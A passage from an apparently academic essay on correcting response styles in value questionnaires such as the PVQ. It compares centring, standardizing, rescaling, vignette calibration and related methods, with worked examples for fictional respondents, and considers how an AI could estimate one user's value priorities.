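Sorokowski and Kowal's main defence was that the love questionnaire had passed tests of measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire works the same way in the groups being compared. Researchers usually check first that the same items belong together in every country, then that a given increase in the trait raises the answers to each item by the same amount everywhere, and finally that people with the same level of the trait give the same answers on average. Comparisons of country averages depend on the last step.

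*Clusters of cultures*, a study of questions about family and gender roles across Europe, reports that tests of cross-national surveys usually find that averages are not fully comparable between countries. This matters for research on values because Schwartz's comparisons of cultures and Inglehart's well-known map of countries, which draws on the World Values Survey, both rely on such averages.

A questionnaire can also pass invariance tests when response styles have distorted its scores. Suppose everyone in a country has A's shift of 0.7 and the questionnaire, like the PVQ, has no reverse-keyed items. All their answers rise together, just as they would if people in that country had more of the trait, so the tests don't detect the shift. Weijters compared paper, telephone and online questionnaires and found that response styles differed between them in ways the usual invariance tests could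 not detect. Even if a questionnaire passed perfectly for two countries, an AI still wouldn't know whether two users in the same country use the scale alike.

### Comparing oneself with the neighbours

People sometimes answer by comparing themselves with those around them, which psychologists call the reference-group effect. A moderately religious person may answer "not like me" to a portrait of a religious person if they live in a devout village, and "like me" if they live in a secular city. They may not favor any part of the scale in either place, but they judge themselves by a different standard in each.

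Judging oneself by comparison with other people can change the order of one's values, which a response style that only shifts all ratings or stretches them by a positive factor cannot do. Suppose the people around P typically put benevolence 0.6 points above the scale's midpoint of 3.5 and self-direction exactly at the midpoint. P's own priorities are +0.8 for benevolence and +0.3 for self-direction. If P judges purely by comparison, benevolence gets 3.5 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 3.7 and self-direction gets 3.5 + 0.3 = 3.8, so P's top two values change places.

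Corrections for response styles don't help, because they shift or stretch the ratings of every value in the same way, while the local standard differs from one value to the next. Unrelated questions and ratings of circles wouldn't reveal the problem either. The effect hides differences between countries, since people don't stand out as devoted to family in a place where everyone is. Within one community, people can still be compared on any single value, because they all measure themselves against the same standard. That may be enough for a survey researcher studying one town, but an AI that needs to know which of P's values comes first would get it wrong.

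### Error or substance

Many survey researchers treat response styles as error. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* gives the usual reason, which is that a style has nothing to do with the content of the question. *Competing for the same value segments?*, a study of Dutch politics, applies this view to values and recommends correcting for differences in people's average ratings. Van Herk and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for treating styles as error. In their data, the ratings did not match national consumer statistics or what respondents reported doing.

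He and colleagues take the opposite view, at least for countries. They combined measures of extreme responding, midpoint responding, acquiescence and socially desirable responding (giving answers that make one look good). A single factor captured 55 percent of the variation between countries. Extreme and socially desirable responding were at one end of this factor and midpoint responding was at the other, while acquiescence contributed little. They compare the factor to a volume button that amplifies or moderates whatever people want to express.

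He and colleagues then compared how "loud" each country's answers were with results from a personality questionnaire that 113,480 working adults in 39 countries had completed. Respondents chose between statements instead of rating them, so a preference for endpoints or midpoints couldn't affect the results. Countries with "louder" answers scored higher on competitiveness and reliance on data, and lower on modesty, caring and consulting others. He and colleagues conclude that national response styles are meaningful in themselves, building on earlier work by Smith, who saw them as part of how a culture prefers to communicate. If that is right, correcting for response styles removes real cultural differences from the data.

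In their comparison of formats, Smith and colleagues found that extreme responding was most common among people who see themselves as self-reliant and in cultures that favour self-reliance. Self-reliance is close to Schwartz's value of self-direction, so correcting for extreme responding might also remove some information about that value. Smith and colleagues still recommend controlling for response styles.

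The evidence linking response styles to personality is inconsistent. He and colleagues found little agreement when they repeated part of their analysis with three other sets of personality data, and they couldn't reproduce the association Harzing had reported between extraversion and extreme responding. *Different Styles, Different Times* (Henninger and Plieninger, 2020) also describes the findings as inconsistent. Kieruj and Moors did find that extreme responders were more likely to describe themselves as sociable and opinionated, with correlations from .21 to .35. But these descriptions came from ratings, which extreme responding could itself have influenced.

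A response style can reflect personality without carrying information about a person's values, which is what a value profile needs. If competitive people like endpoints, we can infer something about their temperament from their 6s, but not that they care more about benevolence than a modest person who ticks 5.

Sometimes it does carry such information. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* describes tests in which people rate possible reactions to a situation, some clearly right and others clearly wrong. More able people chose the endpoints more often, so correcting for endpoint use would have removed part of the ability that the tests measure. Weijters found that people who agreed more than average also tended to disagree more than average, and he thinks both habits partly reflect a willingness to take sides. Someone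 with both habits may really have stronger priorities than W, in which case a correction that made their profiles equal would be a mistake.

### When the effects are small

Weijters's experiment answers Rorer's objection, but a habit can be real and still bias results little. Plieninger (2017), in *Mountain or Molehill?*, simulated questionnaire data with known traits and styles, and varied factors such as the number of reverse-keyed items. The bias could be substantial when the trait was correlated with the style. Otherwise it was generally very small, especially for extreme responding, and reverse-keyed items limited the effect of acquiescence.

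As a rough calculation, if priorities typically differ by 0.6 points between people and an unrelated shift adds 0.3, scores still correlate with the true priorities at 0.6/√(0.36 + 0.09), or about .89. This is a minor loss for a researcher testing whether the priority people give to security is related to age in a large sample.

Extreme responding also does not bias scores in the middle of the scale. *Measurement and control of bias in patient reported outcomes* illustrates this with a neuroticism questionnaire. The bias was zero for people whose expected answers averaged about 3 on the five-point scale, and it grew as that average moved toward either end.

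The sceptics are therefore right about balanced questionnaires whose answers lie near the middle, provided that the style is unrelated to the trait and the aim is to find patterns in a large group. A value profile from the PVQ falls well short of these conditions. The questionnaire has no reverse-keyed items, the profile has to be accurate for one person, and Smith and colleagues' results suggest that extreme responding may be related to at least one of the values. The priorities that should influence an AI most are the ones a person holds or rejects most strongly, and their scores also tend to be far from the middle, where a stretch distorts them most.

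## Centring and rescaling each person's answers

The simplest corrections for response styles use only the answers a person has already given. They subtract the person's average from each of their scores, and sometimes also divide by the spread of those scores. Psychologists call this ipsatization, and it takes a line or two of code.

A respondent's scores depend on the shift *a*, the stretch *s* and two real characteristics of the person, their true level and true spread. The true level is the average of the person's priorities, and it is high for people who care a lot about everything. The true spread is how far apart those priorities are. W's true spread is half of P's.

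The table applies six rescalings to the five respondents. Each cell lists benevolence, self-direction, security and power, in that order.

| Rescaling | P | E | M and W | A | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3, 3.8, 3.2, 2.7 | 5.1, 4.1, 2.9, 1.9 | 3.9, 3.65, 3.35, 3.1 | 5.0, 4.5, 3.9, 3.4 | nothing |
| Centring | 0.8, 0.3, −0.3, −0.8 | 1.6, 0.6, −0.6, −1.6 | 0.4, 0.15, −0.15, −0.4 | 0.8, 0.3, −0.3, −0.8 | shift, level |
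| Standardizing | 1.32, 0.50, −0.50, −1.32 | same as P | same as P | same as P | shift, stretch, level, spread |
| Range 0 to 1 | 1, 0.69, 0.31, 0 | same as P | same as P | same as P | shift, stretch, level, spread |
| Shares of the total | 0.31, 0.27, 0.23, 0.19 | 0.36, 0.29, 0.21, 0.14 | 0.28, 0.26, 0.24, 0.22 | 0.30, 0.27, 0.23, 0.20 | part of shift and level |
| Ranks | 1, 2, 3, 4 | same as P | same as P | same as P | shift, stretch, level, spread |
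| Split at 3.5 | high, high, low, low | same as P | same as P | high, high, high, low | stretch, most of the spread |

No correction in the table removes a response habit and keeps the real characteristic that resembles it. A habit of shifting every answer up or down has the same effect on the scores as a real difference in overall level, and a habit of stretching answers apart has the same effect as a real difference in spread.

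### How each rescaling works

Centring subtracts the person's average score from each of their scores. In the shift-and-stretch model,

score − average = (3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p*) − (3.5 + *a* + *s* × *p̄*) = *s* × (*p* − *p̄*)

where *p̄* is the true level. The shift cancels, and each priority now counts only relative to the person's other priorities. A therefore gets P's profile. E's centred scores are still twice P's and M's are half of them, so centring corrects for acquiescence and does nothing about extreme or midpoint responding.

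Standardizing also divides by the standard deviation of the person's own scores, which is 0.60 for P, 1.21 for E and 0.30 for M:

(score − average) / standard deviation = (*p* − *p̄*) / (standard deviation of the priorities)

Now *s* cancels too, and P, E, M and A all get the same profile. So does W, whose mild leanings an AI would then treat as firm priorities. Some programs divide the squared distances by the number of values minus one, which gives 1.15 and 0.43 instead of 1.32 and 0.50, so a system should stick to one version. *Standardization in psychological research* (Fischer and Milfont, 2010) gives the right formula in a table, but its code for the statistics program SPSS has a misplaced bracket. Anyone who copies the code subtracts the average *divided by* the standard deviation, which leaves the stretch unchanged.

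Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 subtracts a person's lowest score from each of their scores, then divides by the difference between their highest and lowest. Each person's top value becomes 1 and their bottom value 0. This has the same drawbacks as standardizing, and it also relies heavily on two scores, the lowest and the highest. If an answering mistake lowered P's power score from 2.7 to 2.2, P's rescaled security score would rise from 0.31 to 0.48 even though P's answers about security hadn't changed. The method is acceptable where software needs numbers in a fixed range and only the order and rough spacing matter.

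Fischer and Milfont describe a similar-looking formula that uses the lowest and highest points on the scale instead of the person's own lowest and highest scores. On this "percent of maximum possible" measure, P gets 66, 56, 44 and 34, and E gets 82, 62, 38 and 18. It doesn't remove any response style, but it helps when two questionnaires have different numbers of answer options. Programmers might describe either formula as "normalizing to 0–1", so they have to specify which one they used.

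Researchers can turn scores into shares by dividing each score by the person's total. A's shift raises the total, so the gap between the benevolence and power shares is smaller for A (0.095) than for P (0.114). Dividing by the total leaves E's stretch unchanged. The shares also depend on how researchers number the answers. If they code the six answers from 0 to 5 instead of 1 to 6, P's shares become 0.33, 0.28, 0.22 and 0.17. Shares make sense when zero means "none", for example if people divide 100 points among the values, but on the PVQ, the number 1 for "not like me at all" is arbitrary.

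Ranks keep only the order of a person's scores, so they are not affected by any habit that preserves that order. This includes uneven spacing between the answers, which neither centring nor standardizing corrects. But ranks treat a gap of 0.05 between two scores the same as a gap of 1.5, and M's ranks look as reliable as E's even though noise is much more likely to have reversed M's. Ranks are enough if a decision depends only on which of two values comes first and the gap between them is clearly larger than the chance errors.

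Splitting at the midpoint labels each value high or low. This makes E and M look like P but leaves the shift in place, so A also comes out high on security. The midpoint is also hard to justify as a cut on the PVQ, where even a 3 expresses some similarity. Schwartz explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (2021) that he deliberately put more answers on the similar side because people in pretests used that side more. If we cut between 2 and 3 instead, all four of P's values become high. Splitting at the person's own average would remove both the shift and the level. With any of these cuts, two scores a tenth of a point apart can get opposite labels, so a split is useful only for roughly describing scores far from the cut.

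### Side effects of centring

Centred scores sum to zero. Chan (2003), in *Analyzing Ipsative Data in Psychological Research*, calls data ipsative when every person's scores add up to the same total, and warns that researchers who analyse such data like ordinary scores get misleading results. (Questionnaires that force people to choose between statements often produce data of this kind too.)

One misleading result is a set of negative correlations. Take *k* values that are unrelated to each other and vary equally between people, with variance σ². Subtracting each person's average leaves every value with a variance of σ²(*k* − 1)/*k* and gives every pair a covariance of −σ²/*k*. Dividing the second by the first gives their correlation:

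−1 / (*k* − 1)

That is −.33 with four values, −.11 with ten, and about −.06 with 19. The subtraction alone produces this pattern, but anyone looking at the centred data would think that people trade these values off against each other. Even if the values are related to begin with, the average correlation is still −1/(*k* − 1), as long as the centred scores vary equally. The problem is therefore serious with four values but fairly small with the 19 in the long PVQ.

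Ipsatization can also change which questions seem to belong together. Fischer and Milfont looked for the same five personality traits in 150 students' answers before and after ipsatizing. Half of the 50 items were reverse-keyed. On an agreement coefficient where .95 usually counts as good, three of the five traits reached only .77, .86 and .92. The raw data served as the reference, so this result shows that ipsatizing altered the traits but not which version was better. In an earlier study that Borg and Bardi describe, the five traits did not show up in the raw answers of people with little schooling, but they appeared very clearly after each person's average was subtracted.

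A centred score also depends on which other values are in the questionnaire. If we drop power from the example, P's average rises to 3.77 and P's centred score for self-direction falls from 0.3 to 0.03, even though P still rates self-direction 3.8. Two systems that use different lists of values can therefore give the same person different centred scores for a value on both lists, even if they word the question identically.

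Centring also removes real differences in level between people. Suppose one respondent scores 5.8, 5.3, 4.7 and 4.2, and so finds every portrait at least "somewhat like me". Another scores 2.8, 2.3, 1.7 and 1.2, and finds none of them even "a little like me". After centring, both have P's profile. An AI might advise the second person to take a job in care work because of a value he hardly recognizes in himself.

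Fischer and Milfont compare centring and rescaling each person's answers to assuming that everyone has a pie of the same size and differs only in how they cut it. They also give the example of a mouse and an elephant. If we standardize each animal's measurements against the rest of its body, the mouse has the longer tail. This is true relative to body size, but the standardized scores don't show how long either tail is.

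A flat profile can't be standardized or stretched to the range 0 to 1. If somebody answers 4 throughout, the standard deviation and range of their scores are both zero, so either method would mean dividing by zero. Software will report an error for that respondent, but not for one with scores of 3.6, 3.5, 3.5 and 3.4, which standardize to 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. A tenth of a point, which could easily be a slip, then gives a higher standardized score than the 0.8 points by which P puts benevolence above the average.

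### Why raw profiles mislead as well

Leaving the scores unadjusted is no safer when software compares profiles. A common measure is cosine similarity, which multiplies two lists of scores entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the total by the lengths of both lists. A list's length here is the square root of the sum of its squared scores. The result is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for lists that point in opposite directions.

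Another person has the reverse of P's priorities, with power first and benevolence last, and scores 2.7, 3.2, 3.8 and 4.3. The software still rates the two as nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.94, because the products add up to 47.54 and the lengths multiply to 50.46.

The similarity is high because both people average 3.5, which adds 4 × 3.5² = 49 to both the numerator and the denominator. Their priorities add only −1.46 to the numerator and 1.46 to the denominator. Centring removes the 49 from both, leaving a similarity of −1.46/1.46 = −1. Without centring, coding the answers from 0 to 5 would lower the similarity from 0.94 to 0.89, so the uncentred figure depends partly on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

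Once the profiles are centred, the cosine similarity between them equals their correlation. It ignores how widely each profile's answers spread around their mean, so P, E, M, W and A all have a similarity of 1 with each other. A system that centres its profiles and then compares them by cosine in effect standardizes them, even if its designers didn't intend that.

### Rescaling against a group

All the rescalings described so far use one person's answers. Fischer's 2004 review, which Fischer and Milfont summarize, sorts corrections by the statistic they use (the average, the spread or both) and by whose answers it is calculated from. Researchers can average one person's answers to all questions, a group's answers to one question, or everyone's answers to all questions within a culture. "Double standardization" rescales answers first within each person and then within the culture. In the *Journal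 of Cross-Cultural Psychology*, ipsatization was the most common choice and double standardization the second most common.

Rescaling against a group is a poor choice for a personal profile because it removes whatever people share. Our five respondents all rank the four values in the same order, and their average scores are 4.44, 3.94, 3.34 and 2.84. If a system subtracts these averages from each person's scores, P gets −0.14 on all four values and seems to have no priorities. M gets −0.54, −0.29, 0.01 and 0.26, which puts power first and benevolence last.

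Real populations also share many value priorities. Schwartz and Bardi found strong agreement on the order of the ten values across more than 60 countries, as Schwartz reports in his chapter for the European Social Survey. *Why and when you should avoid using z-scores in graphs* warns that scores rescaled in standard deviations can mislead when researchers display profiles or sort people into types. Scores relative to a group show how a person differs from others, but to decide between a safe job and an exciting one, an AI needs to know how much the user values security compared with stimulation.

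### What a person's average rating contains

Schwartz prefers to correct for a person's average rating by including it in the statistical analysis as a control variable, with centring as his alternative. Controlling for the average requires a sample of people, so a system with a single user has to centre the answers unless it uses coefficients from an earlier survey.

He advises against standardizing because it multiplies chance errors. Standardizing turns a quarter-point error in a benevolence score into an error of 0.41 for P and 0.83 for M, whose answers are closer together. M's standardized profile looks just like P's but is much less reliable.

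Schwartz compared Israeli students' answers to the PVQ with their answers to his older questionnaire, in which people rate abstract words such as "equality". With average ratings held constant, the two scores for the same value correlated at between .44 (conformity) and .70 (stimulation), always higher than scores for different values. The corrected scores therefore contain information about particular values, but the comparison can't show that the correction improved them, because it didn't include uncorrected scores.

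Schwartz recommends centring only for some purposes. His 2021 overview describes ratings as measures of absolute importance, from which researchers can derive priorities, which are usually what they want. The manual for the 57-item version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data* (2016), specifies which analyses should use centred scores and which should not. GESIS, a German social-science institute, also recommends centred scores for some analyses of the 21-item version. In that version, universalism has three items and every other value has two, so the ten value scores don't sum exactly to zero when researchers subtract each person's average across all 21 answers.

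Borg and Bardi proposed that people with a high average rating are guided more by their values and should therefore have a stronger sense of purpose. They tested this in a European sample, where the average rating correlated at .22 with having a sense of direction in life, .21 with optimism and .24 with feeling positive about oneself. It correlated at only .11 with religiousness, .09 with meeting friends and .07 with attending religious services.

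Centring weakened some links and strengthened others. The correlation between self-direction and a sense of direction in life fell from .23 to .11, while the one between tradition and good health went from −.10 to −.22. People who put tradition above their other values thus tend to report worse health, while people who simply rate tradition highly differ much less from the rest. The correlation between tradition and religiousness hardly changed (.33 before and .30 after).

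A habit of giving high ratings could produce some of these results, since people with that habit would also rate their own optimism highly. But the habit should also raise ratings of religiousness, where the correlation was only half as large. I expect that both the habit and a real difference in level contribute, but more precise claims would require a measure of one without the other.

Whether to centre the scores matters less for advice on particular choices. Each person's average answer was a poor predictor of specific behaviour such as attending services, and raw and centred scores predicted such behaviour about equally well.

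Supporters of centring also point out that it makes the values look more like Schwartz's circle. Borg and Bardi drew maps in which strongly correlated values lie close together, and measured how badly each map fitted the data. When they forced the values onto a perfect circle, the misfit in the European sample was .045 for centred scores and .101 for raw scores. When they let the values lie anywhere, raw scores fitted at least slightly better in all six samples, and the circular order still appeared. The theory therefore doesn't need centred data, and the neater circle is only weak evidence that centring makes the scores more accurate.

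Maps that also included the respondents needed a third dimension when made from raw scores. The values lay almost in a plane, and a person's distance from that plane correlated at between −.76 and −.87 with their average rating. The average is thus largely separate from the order of the person's priorities, and a system can store it as its own number. Adding it to the centred scores restores the raw ones.

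### When centring adds error

In *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, Rudnev (2020) simulated value scores to find out when centring helps. Centring tended to add bias when the values were positively correlated with each other or with the component they all share. Not centring caused bias when the values were negatively correlated, or when the shared component varied a lot compared with the values themselves. In the published version, Rudnev (2021) reports that centring gave more accurate scores when there was a shared component, except when the values were consistently and positively correlated. He concludes that no general advice is possible.

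A short calculation shows where this pattern comes from. Suppose that priorities vary between people with standard deviation σ, that every pair of the *k* values correlates at ρ, and that shifts vary with standard deviation τ. Leaving out stretch and chance errors, a person's true priority for a value correlates with the two kinds of score as follows:

raw: σ / √(σ² + τ²)

centred: √((*k* − 1)(1 − ρ) / *k*)

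Larger shifts make the raw scores worse but don't affect the centred ones. Positive correlations between the real priorities make the centred scores worse, because the average we subtract then contains more of what we wanted to measure.

In Borg and Bardi's European sample, the raw scores for the ten values correlated at .27 on average. If shifts in how people use the scale produced all of that correlation, raw scores would correlate at .85 with people's true priorities and centred scores at .95. If real differences in level produced all of it, raw scores would match the true priorities exactly and centred scores would correlate with them at .81. Raw and centred scores are equally accurate when shifts account for about 70 percent of what the values share. The same data can therefore support using either, depending on how much of the variation in people's average ratings one attributes to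 shifts.

All this assumes that the aim is to measure how much a person cares about each value in absolute terms. If the aim is to measure relative priority, *p* − *p̄*, centring recovers it whatever the correlations are, again ignoring stretch and chance errors. Rudnev also links ipsatization to the definition of values as an ordered set. He reviews the proposed explanations of the shared component, including response style, social desirability and overall motivation, and finds that none has been proven to be the only explanation.

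Centring is defensible when an AI has to weigh a user's values against each other, as it does in most dilemmas people bring to it. It is the wrong choice when the AI has to judge whether a value matters to the user at all, or whether one user cares about it more than another.

Standardizing also assumes that people differ more in stretch than in true spread. The range of stretches estimated by Benjamin and colleagues implies a typical variation of about 30 percent. If true spreads vary by less than that, standardizing mostly removes differences in response habits. If they vary by more, Schwartz is right to leave the spread alone. Value ratings alone aren't enough to determine which is the case. A cautious system would standardize only if it had outside evidence about the user's stretch, and would treat a nearly flat profile as a reason to ask more questions.

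### Centring on unrelated questions

A person's average contains less of their true level on the trait being measured if it comes from questions about other topics. Mayer (2015) tried this in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Bias using Ipsatization and Response Style Indicators*, with data on family values, such as the belief that children should obey their parents. The data came from 5,010 mothers and 4,686 adolescents in 17 cultural groups. He centred the mothers' family-value scores once on all 137 rating items in the questionnaire and once on 15 randomly chosen items about other topics.

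The two centring methods gave very different results. Czech mothers ranked seventh on the raw scores, first by a wide margin after centring on all items, and thirteenth after centring on the 15 unrelated items. Centring on all items raised their rank because they had given low ratings to much of the rest of the questionnaire. For eight of the cultures, Mayer could compare the results with family values from a separate international study. The raw averages and those centred on unrelated items both correlated with these values at .94, and the averages centred on all items correlated at .63.

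This is good evidence against centring on everything in a questionnaire that covers only a few related topics. But raw scores did just as well as the better method for mothers and clearly better for adolescents (.90 against .73), so the results don't show that the better method improves on raw scores. These figures are all imprecise because they come from only eight cultures. If the separate study also used ratings, the same national habits may have raised its agreement with the raw scores.

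Mayer and Siegenthaler (2017), in *Controlling for Culture-Specific Response Styles in the Value of Children Study*, chose 12 items that correlated with each other as little as possible. Culture accounted for 23 percent of the variation in mothers' raw scores and for 8 to 15 percent after the corrections. Most cultures' ranks changed little, but a few changed a lot. Russian mothers rose from a tie for eleventh out of 16 on the raw scores to first after standardization on the 12 items.

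Mayer and Siegenthaler also cite a rule of thumb from psychological testing that ipsatized scores are appropriate when there are more than ten constructs and the correlations between them are below .30. The PVQ's original ten values are one short of the first condition, and some pairs in the European sample had correlations as high as .57.

In our example, this method can separate response style from real differences in values, which none of the six rescalings can do. Suppose that a plain respondent's answers to unrelated questions average 3.5 with a standard deviation of 1. E's would then have a standard deviation of 2, M's of 0.5, and A's would average 4.2. If we subtract each person's average on the unrelated questions from their raw scores and divide by their standard deviation on those questions, P, E, M and A all get 0.8, 0.3, −0.3 and −0.8, while W keeps 0.4, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.4.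 A plain respondent who really cares more about everything, and so has A's raw scores, gets 1.5, 1.0, 0.4 and −0.1 instead of P's profile.

The example works because everyone's real opinions on the unrelated questions have the same average and spread. With 15 questions and opinions that vary by about a point, chance would move a person's average by roughly 1/√15, or 0.26 points. That hardly matters in a sample of 300 mothers, but for one user it is nearly as large as the typical shift of 0.3 points in Weijters's Belgian data, so the correction could add about as much error as it removes. Halving the chance error would take 60 unrelated questions, more than the long PVQ has in total.

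## Calibrating answers with descriptions of fictional people

Answers to unrelated questions are a poor measure of how an individual uses a rating scale, because people have different opinions about diet, trains and taxes. It would be better to have people rate something that is the same for everyone. In *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, King, Murray and colleagues (2004) proposed short descriptions of fictional people, called anchoring vignettes. Respondents rate themselves and then the fictional people on the same scale. If two respondents rate the same fictional person differently, they probably use the scale differently.

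King and colleagues borrow an example from Amartya Sen to show how self-reports can mislead. Among Indian states, people in Kerala live longest and report the most illness, while people in Bihar, where medical care is very poor, report the least. Anyone who relied on these reports would conclude that Bihar is healthier than Kerala.

Their own five vignettes are about how much say people without clean drinking water have in government. In one, Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who is about to win. In another, Moses can't vote and "suffers in silence". Respondents rate how much say each person has, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People in China rated their own say higher than people in Mexico did, but the corrected results reversed that order. *Anchoring Vignettes (II)*, a Harvard blog post, explains that the Chinese respondents had lower standards for what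 counts as having a say.

### Recoding a self-rating

The simple way to use vignettes is to replace the self-rating with its position among the person's vignette ratings. Three vignettes give seven positions. At positions 2, 4 and 6, the self-rating equals the lowest, middle or highest vignette rating, and at positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 it falls below, between or above them. Someone who answers 4 is at position 6 if they rate the vignettes 2, 3 and 4, but at position 4 if they rate them 3, 4 and 5.

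Only the order of the ratings matters, so a shift, a stretch or uneven spacing between the answers makes no difference. Suppose our five respondents rate three vignettes for each value, describing people whose priority for it is −0.6, 0 and +0.6. Leaving out noise and rounding again, they get these positions:

| Respondent | Vignette ratings | Benevolence | Self-direction | Security | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
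| P | 2.9, 3.5, 4.1 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 2.3, 3.5, 4.7 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| M | 3.2, 3.5, 3.8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| A | 3.6, 4.2, 4.8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| W | 2.9, 3.5, 4.1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

M and W gave identical answers about themselves, but their vignette ratings show that 3.9 for benevolence is a high rating for M but not for W. The method also distinguishes A from a plain respondent who really cares more about everything, whose positions would be 7, 7, 5 and 3. The method produces coarser scores, however. W's top two values are now tied, although W's original ratings had them in the right order.

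Vignettes can also help when people judge themselves against their neighbours, which the other corrections can't do. When P lived among very benevolent people, P's self-rating for benevolence fell to 3.7, below the 3.8 for self-direction. If P holds the fictional people to the same local standard, their benevolence ratings also fall by 0.6, to 2.3, 2.9 and 3.5. P's rating is still above all three, so benevolence returns to position 7, while self-direction stays at 5. This works only if each value has its own vignettes.

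Whole-number answers make this calibration less precise. On the PVQ's six-point scale, M and W would both rate the benevolence vignettes 3, 4 and 4, and themselves 4, so the method could not distinguish them. A slider, or several vignettes at each level, would preserve more of the difference.

### Ties and misordered vignettes

In M's rounded answers, the middle and highest vignettes tie at 4, which is also M's self-rating. M could be at position 4, 5 or 6, so the recoding gives a range instead of a single number. It also gives a range when someone rates the vignettes in the wrong order and their self-rating falls among the misplaced ones.

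Researchers then have to pick a number from the range, and many pick the lowest. Menold, Biddle and colleagues (2023), in *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes*, compared the lowest and highest possible positions in a survey of refugees in Germany, where about 30 percent of the vignette ratings were out of order. The median on each question was between 1 and 2 with the lowest positions and 7 with the highest, so the same answers could put the typical respondent near the bottom of the scale or at the top, depending on a software setting.

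Some of these errors may be harmless. Huang, Wang and Zheng (2021), in *An extended hierarchical ordered probit model robust to heteroskedastic vignette perceptions*, quote a comparison with trees. People who know their own height to the inch may misjudge whether a 200-foot tree is taller than a 206-foot one, but they know that both are taller than they are. Respondents are likely to confuse vignettes far from their own level in the same way, and Huang and colleagues give those vignettes less weight. King and Wand (2007), in *Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses*, developed methods for choosing which vignettes to use.

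### Estimating the thresholds

The alternative to recoding is a statistical model of the thresholds at which a person moves from one answer to the next. If *y* is the person's true level, the person gives answer *k* when *y* lies between thresholds τₖ₋₁ and τₖ. In the standard model as Huang and colleagues write it,

τ₁ = γ₁ × *z* + *u*

τₖ = τₖ₋₁ + exp(γₖ × *z*)

Here *z* stands for background variables such as age, sex and education, the γs are weights the model estimates, and *u* is a term specific to each person. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order.

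The model assumes that each vignette has one true level, the same for everybody apart from chance errors, and that people apply the same thresholds to the vignettes as to themselves. If older people rate the same vignettes lower than younger people do, the model estimates higher thresholds for older people and adjusts their self-ratings upward.

Once the weights are known, only some of the respondents need to rate vignettes. This saves money in a large survey, but it's of little use to an AI with one user. A user who skips the vignettes gets the thresholds typical of people with the same background, and Weijters found that background is a poor predictor of a person's own style. Even for users who rate the vignettes, *u* only shifts all the thresholds up or down together. The gaps between thresholds depend only on background, so if M and W have the same age, sex and education, the model gives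 them the same stretch.

The model reflects most researchers' aims. *A Hard Test of Individual Heterogeneity in Response Scale Usage*, a study from Qatar, points out that vignette research has mostly compared groups and neglected differences between individuals who share a culture.

### Do people read the vignettes alike?

Both methods depend on two assumptions. The first, vignette equivalence, is that everyone understands a vignette the same way, apart from random error. The second, response consistency, is that people rate themselves by the same standard they use for the fictional people. The second would fail if, for example, people demanded more of themselves than of others.

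Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. To test equivalence, they used vignette ratings from 9,375 people for mobility and 8,788 people for memory and learning. If everyone reads the vignettes the same way, the perceived distance between any two shouldn't depend on who is reading. That distance clearly differed between countries for all four questions they tested.

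Within countries, the mobility vignettes passed in Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, and failed in Tanzania, Bangladesh, Indonesia and Vietnam. But Ghana, Kenya and South Africa had only 105 to 213 respondents each, compared with 1,003 to 2,970 in the countries where the vignettes failed, and a small sample makes it harder to detect a difference. India, with 1,307 respondents, is the only convincing pass. Large samples also make it easier to detect differences too small to matter, and when Hirve and colleagues plotted the mobility vignettes, the vignettes' perceived levels looked much the same everywhere.

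Pictures make vignettes easier to tell apart, but many people still don't put them in the intended order. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which 3,149 people in the United States rated either written descriptions or photographs of people with pain, poor sleep, limited mobility or low mood. Photographs raised the share who put three vignettes in the intended order from 18 to 74 percent for sleep and from 48 to 80 percent for pain, but only from 20 to 43 percent for mobility.

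Even so, equivalence failed for all four sets of photographs and three of the four sets of texts. Men thought the person in mild pain was worse off than women did, and Hispanic respondents who took the survey in Spanish thought so more than white respondents did. Equivalence held only for the written sleep vignettes, but people could hardly tell those apart.

### Do people rate themselves by the same standard?

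Response consistency is harder to test, because researchers need another way to measure people's true levels. Hirve and colleagues used walking speed, grip strength and memory tests. They estimated one set of thresholds from the vignettes and another from how people with given test results rated themselves. The two sets differed markedly in Ghana, South Africa and India, the three countries with such tests. This is evidence against the assumption, but not very strong evidence, because the samples were small (293 people for mobility, only 40 of them in India) and grip strength and walking speed may miss part of what people mean by difficulty in moving around.

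Hu and colleagues compared thresholds by eye and found minor discrepancies for pain. For the other three topics, the photographs seemed to satisfy the assumption better than the texts.

Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, concluded that the assumption held in their study of 423 people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. They based this on overlapping confidence intervals for most of the thresholds. This is a weaker test than the one Hirve and colleagues used, because small samples have wide intervals that overlap easily.

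### Does the correction improve the scores?

A correction can be useful even if its assumptions are only roughly true. Menold and colleagues asked 183 English-speaking and 121 Arabic-speaking refugees about their experiences with health care. The raw answers failed every level of measurement invariance between the two languages. When the researchers recoded the answers relative to the vignettes, using the lowest possible positions, the same items grouped together in both languages and were related to the underlying trait with similar strength. Whether averages were comparable depended on the statistical method. Neither using the highest possible positions nor controlling for demographics without vignettes improved comparability.

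Weiss and Roberts found a larger change in a personality questionnaire. They wrote three vignettes for each of five traits. In the ones for conscientiousness, Sophia is careless, Jacob is reliable but easily distracted, and Emma always does a thorough job. Recoding raised the reliability of every trait score in both countries. The reliability of the agreeableness score in Rwanda rose from .32 to .87 on a coefficient that normally runs from 0 to 1.

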